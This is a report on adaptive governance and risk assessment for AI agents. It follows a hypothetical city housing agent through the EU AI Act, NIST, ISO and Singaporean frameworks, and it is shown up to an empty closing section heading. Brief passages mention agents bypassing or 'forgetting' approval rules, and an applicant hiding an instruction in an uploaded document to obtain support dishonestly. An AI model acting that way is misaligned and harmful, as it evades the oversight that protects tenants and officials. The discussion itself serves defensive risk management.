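# Adaptive governance and risk management for AI agents

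## AI agents, scaling and the idea of adaptive governance

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal a person has set. While a chatbot can explain how to apply for housing assistance, an agent can open the applicant's file, fill in the form and send it. Many agents run on large language models, which also power chatbots. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork.

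Organisations often approve software once, before it goes into service. For an AI agent, that approval is soon out of date, as more people use the agent, somebody connects it to another database, or the supplier replaces its model with a stronger one. Adaptive governance addresses this problem by having the people responsible plan in advance how they will gather evidence and use it to revise the agent's controls or the law that applies to it. The idea is nearly fifty years old and comes from the management of forests, rivers and fisheries.

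### The parts of an agent

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, lists the parts of an agent. The model interprets the request and plans a series of steps. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps or conversations. Tools let the model act on other systems, for instance by writing to a database or making a payment, and shared protocols standardise how agents connect to tools and to one another.

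The remaining parts are for safety. Access controls restrict what the agent can see, use or change. Guardrails are automatic checks that catch unsafe or forbidden behaviour before, during or after an action. Human approvals block an action until a person approves it. Logs record what the agent did, so that someone can later find out what went wrong and who should be held accountable.

Two properties of the assembled system matter most for governance. The action space is the set of actions an agent can take, which its tools and permissions determine. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides how to act without human direction or approval, and it depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent can have much of one and little of the other. IMDA describes a software agent that may search and read any file to diagnose a fault without asking anyone,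 but cannot write to any of them, so it has a small action space and considerable autonomy. Another agent may browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step, which gives it a large action space and little autonomy.

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. IMDA lists the range of an agent's actions as a factor that affects severity, and the agent's autonomy as one that affects likelihood. Adding a payment tool therefore affects severity, while removing an approval step affects likelihood, even if an organisation describes both changes as giving the agent more to do.

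### An invented example

A hypothetical city uses an AI agent in its housing-assistance office. At first the agent only drafts applications. A caseworker reads, corrects and files each one, and the office handles 500 cases a month. After a good year, the city wants the agent to submit applications itself and decide whether to renew each household's support. The volume would rise to 50,000 cases a month.

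If the agent gets 0.5% of cases wrong both before and after the change, it makes 2.5 errors a month at 500 cases and 250 at 50,000. Each error can also do more harm. A wrong draft takes a caseworker a few minutes to fix, while a wrong refusal can leave a tenant without money for rent, and no one now checks the refusal before it takes effect. Caseworkers make mistakes too, perhaps in more than one case in 200, so the 250 errors are not necessarily a reason to reject the plan. But the city approved the agent for drafting, and that approval cannot cover the new plan.

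### Three kinds of scaling

Scaling an AI agent can mean using it more, giving it wider permissions, connecting it to more agents, or running it on a more capable model. Each of these changes can make an earlier approval outdated for a different reason.

More use multiplies errors, as the city's arithmetic shows, and also reveals failures that nobody had seen. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 would occur about once in twenty months at the old volume, so the city could easily have approved the agent without seeing it. At the new volume it would occur five times a month. Drug regulators know this problem well. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, point out that a clinical trial follows a relatively small and uniform group of fairly healthy adults, and that the real trial arguably starts afterwards, when a much larger and more varied population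 takes the drug.

Higher volume also makes human checking less effective. Going from 500 drafts a month to 50,000 raises the number to check each working day from about 25 to about 2,500. IMDA warns that agents act too fast for people to catch every unauthorised action in time, and that constant approval requests cause alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

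Wider permissions increase the harm an agent's mistakes can cause. An agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt it, but if it can also write to the database, send letters or refuse payments, some of its mistakes become hard to undo. When agents are connected, an error in one step can also carry over into the next. In IMDA's example, a supply chain system orders far too much or too little stock because of an inventory figure invented in an earlier step. Agents may also work against each other, for example when one offers refunds to settle complaints and another is set up to block refunds. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this conflict.

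Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci (2026), in *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance*, go further and say that risk grows exponentially with a system's reach. Their article draws on company cases and does not measure a growth rate, so "exponential" is better read as a warning than as a quantity. Still, errors could plausibly spread from one agent to another. In the city, the housing agent might pass a misread income figure to another agent that handles school meals, and the same family would lose out twice.

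A more capable model can call an approval into question even when volume and permissions stay the same, because the city tested the old model. A stronger model can use more of the action space it already has. The difference may be large for a "computer use" agent, which works through an ordinary computer and browser and can in principle do whatever a person could do there. According to IMDA, automation bias also becomes a bigger concern as agents become more capable, especially where the system has performed reliably in the past. A better model may therefore make fewer errors, but staff may be less likely to catch each one that remains. In one of IMDA's case studies, the team that built a report-drafting system at the consultancy PwC in Singapore watches for changes to the underlying model and handles each update through a formal change process.

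### From ecosystems to AI

In the 1970s, environmental planners typically surveyed a site before a project, predicted the effects and set rules. *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, Bazykin and colleagues, 1978) proposed continual monitoring and adjustment instead, because such surveys are only "snapshots", in the foreword's term, of a constantly changing world. IIASA, the international research institute in Austria that supported the work, summarized the book for managers in *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), which describes the aim as an "ongoing, evolving program rather than a one-shot attack". In Canada, insecticide protected forests and timber jobs from the spruce budworm, but years of spraying left the forest more vulnerable to outbreaks, and by then the few remaining options were costly. IIASA counted some 30 experiments with the adaptive approach since 1974 and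 judged that they proved its usefulness. That judgment deserves some caution because the institute had helped to develop the method.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known description of the lock-in problem in 1980. In a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wrote that people can still control a technology early on but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His remedies included keeping options open, favouring decisions that people can later correct, and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. If the city dismisses its caseworkers once the agent decides renewals, it can no longer go back to the old procedure when the agent fails.

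In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, a review of research on shared resources such as fisheries, Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003) chose the term "adaptive governance" over the older "adaptive management" because control is difficult and the people involved differ in values, interests and power. Fixed rules are likely to fail because they put too much confidence in current knowledge.

Their account of Canada's northern cod shows how that happens even with plenty of data. Fishery scientists in the 1980s estimated that the stock was recovering, and the government set generous catch limits. Inshore fishers were catching ever-smaller fish and doubted the estimates, but the scientists had tuned their assessment to landings from the offshore fleet. The fishery collapsed and the government closed it. Anyone who judges a housing agent by its citywide average and ignores what tenants' advisers in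 one district are seeing could make the same mistake.

Dietz and colleagues also list conditions that make shared resources easier to govern. One is cheap monitoring, which agents with good logs make fairly achievable. Another is a moderate pace of change, but agents are changing too fast to meet it.

The strictest definition comes from McCray and colleagues, who surveyed US environmental, health and safety regulation. They reserve the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that commit in advance to re-evaluating an existing policy and make a systematic effort to produce new facts for that purpose. Only five of the 32 initiatives they surveyed met the definition. Some agencies had altered or dropped rules without studying their effects. The US highway safety agency had published studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.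 Interest in the approach later spread to newer technologies. The International Risk Governance Council's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), the report of a 2016 conference it held, covers autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, then made the case for adaptive governance of AI systems that produce text, images and code. They argue that legislators tend to write a law and leave it unchanged for five or ten years, while expert knowledge of generative AI can become outdated within months. They want governance and technology to develop together, with companies, academics, civil society and citizens taking part alongside government. Their support for this comes mostly from other fields, such as public health during COVID-19. They concede that nobody has yet settled which governance measures work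 for AI.

### The loop

The same sequence of steps appears in most of this literature, though none of these works presents it in quite this form. In the city's original arrangement, the sequence might look like this.

1. **Set a control.** A caseworker reads every draft before filing it.
2. **State the assumption behind the control.** The agent gets about one draft in 200 wrong, and caseworkers have the time and attention to notice.
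3. **Gather evidence.** Caseworkers log every correction, and an auditor from outside the housing office checks the log against a sample of files.
4. **Compare the evidence with a trigger fixed in advance.** If caseworkers catch everything, the city expects 2.5 corrections a month. It decides before launch that seven or more in a month will reopen the assessment. By chance alone that would happen about one month in seventy. Three months in a row with no corrections at all will also reopen it, since the likelier explanations are that the agent has changed or that caseworkers have stopped reading.
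5. **Tighten, keep or relax the control.** The city might confine the agent to simple cases, leave things as they are, or, after a long run of good audits, let caseworkers skip the fields that have never needed correcting.

The second step is easy to leave out, but the city's expansion plan shows why it is useful. Once the assumption is written down, anyone can see that it fails at 2,500 cases a day, before any new cases come in. The outside auditor in the third step has a precedent. In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified, the people who assessed the evidence worked at some distance from the people who decided whether to change the rule.

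### Two levels

An organisation can run this loop in weeks. Lanzolla and colleagues describe a bank that tested each new lending model on 100 existing client files and had its relationship managers compare the results with their own judgement. The bank approved a model only once its results matched the managers' judgement well enough and the bank understood why they sometimes differed. It kept reviewing samples after launch. IMDA uses "adaptive governance" more loosely, to mean that teams understand the technology well enough to update their approach quickly. That understanding is useful, but a busy organisation can put off updates indefinitely if it hasn't decided in advance what will trigger them.

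For a lawmaker, the control is a rule that binds many organisations, and one pass through the loop may take years. Dietz and colleagues cite a 1994 negotiation over US rules on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water. The parties reached an interim agreement that committed them to collecting new information and reconsidering the rule on that basis.

Both levels of governance are needed, because the city's correction log provides evidence that a legislature could hardly gather by itself, and the law can set minimum controls that the city must keep however good its figures look. Dietz and colleagues argue for institutions nested in several layers, with some redundancy, because control from a single centre has often failed, as in the cod fishery.

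### Light regulation and unplanned change

Adaptive rules can be strict from the start, although companies that dislike binding rules have reason to treat adaptive governance as another name for light regulation. Reuel and Undheim reject that reading. They argue that voluntary codes can serve as test beds, but that the law should still require minimum safety standards based on current knowledge and improve them as knowledge grows. Revision can also tighten or loosen a rule, and McCray and colleagues report that reviews of US air-quality standards have led to both.

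Rules also change without a plan, typically after a disaster, a pattern McCray and colleagues call "reality bites back". In the city, for example, a newspaper might report a wrongful eviction, and the council might switch the agent off, then switch it on again a few months later without having learned how often such errors occur.

Planned revision also has drawbacks. McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to make someone comply with a rule that the regulator may soon soften, and some officials told them that their budgets did not allow for re-examining old rules. Reuel and Undheim add that rapid revision can leave gaps in oversight, crowd out careful analysis and make businesses uncertain about what the law will require. Scheduled reviews with published timetables would reduce that uncertainty, and outside review boards could look for the gaps. Regulatory capture, in which an industry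 bends the rules to its own interest, is harder to address. Each revision gives companies another chance to press their case, and according to Reuel and Undheim, most of the expertise a regulator would need to answer them is inside those companies.

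## Choosing the laws and standards that apply

To find the minimum controls the law requires for its housing agent, the city needs to know what the agent does and whom it affects more than how it works internally.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, sorted common agents into nine categories, such as customer service, recruitment and coding, and listed the EU rules that each category's actions trigger. Most of these agents share the same basic design, but the rules that apply to them differ greatly. An agent that screens CVs falls under the EU AI Act's demanding rules for high-risk systems, while one that summarises meeting notes triggers only the Act's transparency duties. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to begin by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects.

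### Four questions to ask of the inventory

With that inventory in hand, an organisation can ask where the agent operates, in which sector, who supplies it and what it decides.

Whether a law written for AI applies depends on location. The EU AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley explains, so a European city and its American supplier would both have duties under it. A city in the United States that serves only its own residents would fall outside the Act. It would have to follow federal, state and local law, and could use the American framework described below as a voluntary guide.

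Further laws apply depending on the agent's sector. In the mapping by Nannini and colleagues, an agent that suggests diagnoses may count as a medical device, one that gives investment advice comes under financial regulation, and one that helps run essential infrastructure comes under cybersecurity law. Most categories of agent handle names, emails or financial records, so data protection law almost always applies, regardless of how the AI Act treats the system.

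The EU regulates the model and the agent separately, so a company's obligations depend on its place in the supply chain. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them and report incidents. The provider of the finished agent and the deployer each have their own obligations. *Regulating AI Agents (2026)* argues that agents widen existing information gaps between these three parties. A deployer can become a provider under the law, for example by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

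What the agent decides usually matters most under the EU Act, and the answer can change when somebody grants a single new permission.

### How the EU AI Act sorts agents

The Act has no category for agents but covers them as "AI systems", whose definition allows for varying levels of autonomy and for outputs that influence physical or virtual environments.

*AI Act*, the European Commission's public overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. High-risk systems, the second level, are legal but must meet requirements such as risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The third level carries transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. The Act leaves the remaining systems largely unregulated.

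An agent can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity check before sale, as many medical devices do. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include employment, education, policing and essential public services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both routes with examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but regulators are likely to start from the Commission's reading. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

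Three parts of the draft are directly relevant to agents. In the first, the European Commission says that human involvement has no effect on whether a use falls within Annex III, although many organisations assume that a system is low-risk if a person approves each action. The Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also exempt a system from the high-risk class.

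The draft also limits exemptions for connected agents. Suppose a city used one agent to collect income records, another to compare them with the rules and a third to write the decision letter. If their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission would treat them as a single high-risk system, even if one of them would have been exempt alone. Parts can stay outside that system if they are separable and their outputs do not materially influence the individual case.

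General-purpose agents raise a different problem because the supplier may not know how customers will use them. Under the draft, an agent is high-risk if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The European Commission adds that excluding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them.

Even a system on the Annex III list can escape the high-risk class through what the Commission calls a filter. The provider must show that the system does one of four things:

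- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders
- an improvement to work that a person has already finished
- a check for patterns or inconsistencies in past decisions, with proper human review
- a preparatory task that comes before the real assessment

The provider makes this judgement itself, though regulators can challenge it. The filter is never available to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their economic situation or reliability.

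The European Commission's examples show that small differences in what a system does can change whether it qualifies for the filter. A chatbot qualifies if it tells a caseworker an applicant's age and the caseworker reviews the information, but not if it answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility, because those answers materially influence the decision. Software that returns incomplete forms may qualify, but software that flags possible fraud is high-risk, because a flag can delay or stop someone's payments even when a person investigates it.

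### Classifying the housing agent

If the city is in the EU, its original agent, which only drafts applications, is probably not high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, a tool that matches people with support services and pre-fills their applications falls outside the Annex III use. However, that tool uses anonymised data, while the housing agent opens a named person's file. If the agent only copies facts into a form, the city's supplier could reasonably argue either that it falls outside the Annex III use or that its task is preparatory.

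That argument fails as soon as the agent assesses the household. If it notes that a family "appears eligible" or ranks urgent cases first, it is evaluating eligibility or setting priorities for a public benefit. Both uses are high-risk, even though a caseworker makes the final decision.

The expansion plan is a much clearer case. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and the European Commission names housing benefits and social housing as examples. An agent that decides whether to renew a household's support does this. The filter would not change this, because assessing a household's finances and circumstances is very likely profiling. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Essential Services Spotlight (2026)*, also expects many systems that judge eligibility for benefits to count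 as profiling. Requiring the caseworker's signature again would make the agent safer but would not change its risk class.

The city should also check whether the ban on social scoring covers its design. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is one that scores applicants for social housing, using behavioural and financial data to predict fraud or long-term dependency. The Commission specifies that the example applies only if the scoring is not prohibited.

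### When the rules start to apply

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in 2026 through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow did not exist yet.

The Act now applies in stages, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Most of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the remaining rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026. The rules for Annex III systems, including the housing agent, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products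 from 2 August 2028.

Public authorities may have longer to comply for high-risk systems already in use. McCann FitzGerald interprets the change as giving them until 2 August 2030 for systems in use before 2 December 2027. The draft guidelines still give the original cut-off of 2 August 2026, so the city should confirm the cut-off with its regulator before relying on the later one.

If the city begins automated renewals just before the later cut-off, it could have 32 months before the high-risk rules apply to its agent. At 50,000 cases a month and an error rate of 0.5%, the agent would handle 1.6 million cases in that time and make about 8,000 errors. Data protection law and ordinary rights of appeal would still apply to those errors. A significant change in the system's design would end the extra time early, and a city that expects to replace its model every year can hardly count on avoiding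 one. It would do better to design for the high-risk rules from the start.

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are harder to design for because the EU has not finished the supporting standards. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Nannini and colleagues describe it as the backbone of a set of interdependent standards, with separate ones for risk management, cybersecurity, data and bias. A provider can apply the quality management standard now but must work out most of the rest from the text of the Act.

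### Voluntary frameworks

Most of the other frameworks are voluntary, and the best known comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (2023)* divides the work into four functions. An organisation *governs* by setting policies and deciding who is responsible. It *maps* the system's purpose, its setting and the people it may affect. It then *measures* the risks it has mapped, by testing and tracking them, and *manages* them by deciding which to treat first and how. Governing continues throughout the other three. In the housing office, mapping would identify tenants as affected even though they never use the agent, and measuring would use the log of caseworkers' corrections.

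The framework is deliberately general, and NIST publishes "profiles" that adapt it to a technology or sector. The project's web page, *NIST's AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. NIST is also revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 1.0 treats managing harmful bias as part of trustworthy AI, and it is unclear how much of that material will remain. An organisation that adopts the framework for its treatment of fairness should record which version it uses.

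Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the same approach to agents in their *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* of February 2026. The profile keeps NIST's four functions and adds practices for systems that plan and use tools. It is the easiest extension to adopt for a team that already works with the NIST framework, though it has no official standing.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published several documents on AI governance and risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to run its AI work, and an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. Two other documents give guidance and cannot be used for certification: ISO/IEC 23894, which covers managing AI risks and is adapted from ISO's general risk standard, and ISO/IEC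 42005, published in 2025, which covers assessing a system's impact on people and society.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove that a supplier's agent is lawful, though the supplier may well offer it to the city as proof. Nannini and colleagues point out that the standard carries no presumption of conformity with the EU Act, and argue that it manages risk to the organisation while the Act protects people outside it. They slightly overstate the contrast, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess consequences for individuals and society. Even so, the certificate covers how the supplier manages AI and does not establish how often this agent wrongly refuses a tenant.

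The framework from Singapore's IMDA is the only one here that a national regulator has built around agents. It groups its advice under four dimensions: assessing and limiting risks at the outset, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and helping end users to act responsibly. IMDA has applied these to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with limited security controls. Under the first dimension, it advises against using OpenClaw as supplied in mission-critical settings. Under the second, it recommends that the surrounding system enforce human approval where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an approval rule that exists only in its instructions. It also advises that testers attempt forbidden actions to see whether the limits hold, and that staff learn how careless use causes harm. If monitoring later reveals an anomaly,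 the organisation should return to the earlier dimensions and reassess.

On 30 April 2026, the US National Security Agency joined Australia's cyber security centre and others in releasing *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NSA, 2026). A notice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (CISA, 2026). The guidance concentrates on critical infrastructure, including defence, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, partners release agentic AI guidance*. In a passage that the agent company TinyFish quotes, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to plan deployments by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This advice gives the housing office another reason to keep its caseworkers.

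More American material is coming from the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched in February 2026. The launch notice, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative's early output was mainly consultation. NIST requested information on agent security and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, arranged listening sessions for finance, health care and education.

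NIST also issued a concept paper on how an agent should prove its identity and its permissions. If the housing agent logs in with a caseworker's password, for example, nobody can tell afterwards which of them changed a file. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk, scheduled for November, on NIST's next steps. So far, the initiative lets organisations influence future standards but gives them little to comply with today.

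### The frameworks compared

The table compares the frameworks on safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and fundamental rights, the concerns that matter most to people affected by an agent.

| Framework | Legal force | Who is bound | Concerns covered | What to do when the system changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; rules for Annex III systems start in December 2027 | Model developers, providers, deployers, importers and distributors within its scope | All five, with data protection law alongside | Yes: certain changes reopen compliance |
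| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary; under revision | Nobody | Safety, privacy, fairness and accountability; rights as one kind of harm | In general terms: monitor the system and manage changes |
| Berkeley agentic profile | Voluntary | Nobody | Follows the NIST framework, with additions for agents | Follows the NIST framework |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; certifiable | Organisations that adopt it or accept it by contract | Mainly accountability; the others through risk and impact assessments | Yes: reassess at planned intervals and after significant changes |
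| ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary guidance | Nobody | Safety, privacy, fairness and accountability | In general terms: keep reviewing risks |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary guidance | Nobody | All five, as effects on people and society | Yes: review and update the assessment |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Voluntary guidance | Nobody | Safety, privacy, fairness and accountability | Yes: manage changes and reassess after anomalies |
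| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Voluntary guidance | Nobody | Mainly safety, through security | In part: keep deployments reversible |
| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | None so far | Nobody | Mainly security and identity | Not yet |

Only one of the nine documents is law, and its most demanding rules will not apply to a system like the housing agent for at least another year. Until then, the city can best hold its supplier to the voluntary documents through the purchasing contract. If the contract required the supplier to have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and to give notice before replacing the model, the city would have a remedy if the supplier failed to comply.

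Coverage is also weakest for fundamental rights. The frameworks written specifically for agents mostly cover errors, security and control, while the documents that cover effects on people's rights most fully contain little about agents. HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing effects on human rights, could fill part of that gap. An organisation that used only the newest agent guidance could end up with an agent that is secure but refuses people it should accept.

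Most entries in the last column let the organisation decide which changes are significant. The city's own rule, which reopens the assessment after seven corrections in a month, is more precise than any of them.

The EU's risk classes also don't account for some of the ways an agent can scale, because they depend on its intended purpose. Giving the agent power over renewals makes it high-risk, but raising its volume a hundredfold or running it on a much stronger model does not if its purpose stays the same. Developers' own safety frameworks address some of the dangers of stronger models, but managing growth in volume is left almost entirely to the deployer.

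### Do frameworks built for single systems fit agents?

Critics object that most of these frameworks assume one fairly stable system, with a known supplier and a person who examines its output. Agents change their plans as they work, use other companies' tools and hand tasks to one another. Nannini and colleagues cite ISO/IEC 42005, whose method for identifying affected people works well for a single agent. But when one agent delegates to several others, the people those others affect may never appear in the first agent's assessment, and the standard has no procedure for following the chain of delegation. The same paper finds a similar problem in a draft ISO standard on human oversight, which assumes a bounded system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer.

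The usual reply is that profiles can extend a general framework without replacing it. The Berkeley profile does this for agents, and NIST has drafted a profile that extends its separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI. This approach is practical because organisations keep their existing roles and procedures, and experts can update a profile much faster than a legislature can rewrite a law. Some newer documents avoid the problem by covering groups of agents directly. The five-country security guidance focuses on systems of several agents working together, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, and under the EU's draft guidelines, linked agents are assessed as a whole when they serve one high-risk purpose.

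Profiles answer the objection well when one organisation controls all the agents, because it can add the missing risks to its own list. They help less when the agents belong to different organisations. For instance, the school-meals agent that receives a misread income figure from the housing agent might belong to another authority. The housing office may assess only its own decisions, while the school authority may assume that the figure is correct. A longer list of risks would not help unless somebody had a duty to trace the figure from one system to the other and had access to both.

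## Assessing an agent's risk before deployment

EU law puts the version of the housing agent that decides renewals in the same high-risk class as software that screens CVs. That class is too broad to determine how this agent might harm a tenant, how often that would happen, or whether the city should deploy it. The city has to answer those questions in its own risk assessment, which starts with the agent's task and ends when someone accepts or rejects the risk that remains after controls.

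### Describing the task and listing what the agent can reach

The city should first ask whether the task needs an agent. IMDA notes that a deterministic workflow, software that follows the same steps every time, suits some uses better. Tenants send the housing office payslips, bank statements and letters in many formats, and a language model is well suited to reading them. Comparing a household's income with a published limit is arithmetic, which ordinary software can do without inventing a figure. If the city uses the agent only to read the documents, it removes some of the risk before scoring begins.

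The city's next step is to add detail to the inventory it drew up to find the applicable laws. Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, recommend listing every tool and resource the agent can use at each stage of its cycle of planning, acting, observing and reflecting. Each capability then goes into a risk register with a matching risk and a concrete scenario. In their healthcare example, an agent with access to patient records might write a summary that reveals a patient's identity, and a link to insurers' systems might let an attacker trick the agent into misreporting someone's eligibility.

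The inventory also covers communication with other agents, so the housing office would have to record that its agent sends income figures to the school-meals agent.

### Working from capabilities to harms

In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) offer a method for turning such an inventory into a list of harms. Their Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech Singapore, starts from what an agent can do, such as run code, search the internet or make payments. They prefer capabilities to tools because many tools do the same job and a single tool can allow many different actions. Controls written for each tool would soon be inconsistent and out of date.

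GovTech's *About the ARC Framework* separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from capability risks, which apply only to agents with a particular ability. Baseline risks come from an agent's components, such as its model and memory, and from the design of the whole system, including its access controls and monitoring. For each risk, the team records its source, how the failure happens, and what harm follows. An agent may fail because it performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool it relies on breaks.

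When the housing agent moves from drafting to deciding, it gains two capabilities on the ARC list: "official communication", which means sending messages on the organisation's behalf without human oversight, and "business transactions". The register would therefore need new entries, such as the agent misreading a payslip and sending a refusal, or an applicant hiding an instruction in an uploaded document and obtaining support dishonestly.

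For deliberate attacks like that one, IMDA recommends threat modelling, which means working out the steps an attacker could take. It also suggests taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data moves through the system. Khoo and colleagues consider threat modelling too complex for many developers without security training. The housing office could probably compile the capability list itself and ask the city's security staff to model the attacks.

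Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. That keeps the risk register short but may leave out harms that have no precedent. The hazards they list mainly concern security and safety, so the city needs a separate impact assessment for tenants' rights.

### Judging severity and likelihood

IMDA lists five factors that affect severity. The domain matters because an agent that executes financial transactions has less room for error than one that summarises internal meetings. Access to sensitive data makes leaks possible, especially if the agent's memory lasts from one session to the next. An agent with access to external systems can also pass data to third parties or overload their systems with requests. The last two factors are the scope of the agent's actions and whether they can be reversed. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting, but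 it cannot take back an email to an outsider.

Another five factors affect likelihood. An agent with more autonomy is less predictable than one that follows a set procedure, and complex tasks offer more opportunities for error. External systems are also a factor here because they can expose the agent to malicious instructions. If another company supplies or runs the agent, the deployer may know little about how it works. The last factor is system complexity, such as the use of several interacting agents.

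The table gives one reasonable scoring of the housing agent, with "high" meaning that a factor adds a lot of risk.

| Factor | Affects | As a drafter | As a decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Severity | Medium: a caseworker makes the decision | High: errors affect rent directly |
| Sensitive data | Severity | High: household finances | High: the same files |
| External systems | Severity | Low: city files only | Medium: an outside payment service |
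| Scope of action | Severity | Low: fills in a draft | High: submits, renews and refuses |
| Reversibility | Severity | Low: a caseworker corrects the draft | High: missed rent can lead to eviction |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Low: a caseworker checks every draft | High: nobody checks before the decision takes effect |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Low: copies facts into a form | High: judges a household's circumstances |
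| Exposure to outsiders | Likelihood | Medium: reads applicants' documents | Medium: reads the same documents |
| Third-party supply | Likelihood | Medium: an outside supplier | Medium: the same supplier |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Low: one agent | Medium: shares figures with other agents |

Seven of the ten factors rise, although the same model could power both versions, so testing the model alone would miss most of what changes. Like the drafter, the agents in one of IMDA's case studies handle sensitive data but have narrow powers. Bank of Singapore uses them to read clients' tax and property documents and draft memos on the source of the clients' wealth, while human reviewers make the decisions.

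IMDA describes its list as non-exhaustive, and one important omission is the number of cases. Suppose 2.5 drafts a month contain errors and caseworkers catch nine out of ten of them. About one error would then reach a household every four months. The decider would make 250 errors a month, and all of them would reach a household. That is a thousandfold increase, with a factor of 100 from volume and a factor of ten from the loss of review. A likelihood score expressed only per case would not reflect the hundredfold increase from volume.

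The list may change because Singapore's government is reviewing its frameworks to account for increasingly autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

To prioritise risks, Khoo and colleagues score each from one to five for impact and for likelihood. The organisation then sets a minimum for each score, and any risk that reaches both needs explicit controls. Khoo and colleagues demonstrate this on two hypothetical agents. The first searches the web and writes research reports, and 38 risks from the register apply to it. With minimums of three for impact and four for likelihood, ten of those risks need explicit controls, and the team has to adopt or adapt 17 controls. The second writes and launches simple web applications for people who cannot code. Of the 48 risks that apply to it, 25 reach both minimums,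 partly because its more cautious owner sets the minimum likelihood at three.

The filter makes the work manageable, but it can drop a catastrophic risk for being rare. If a leak of every tenant's file scored five for impact and two for likelihood, it would fail both companies' tests. The city could avoid this by keeping every risk that scores five for impact, however unlikely it seems. Khoo and colleagues leave empirical validation of their risks and controls to future work, so nobody yet knows how well the filter picks out the risks that later cause harm.

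Likelihood scores should be based on tests where possible. In *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, Chee (2026) reports on a government starter kit released in October that covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. But small tests provide limited reassurance. If the agent decided 600 past renewals without a mistake, the city could be 95% confident only that its error rate was below about 0.5%, which would still allow 250 errors a month.

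### Choosing controls and accepting what remains

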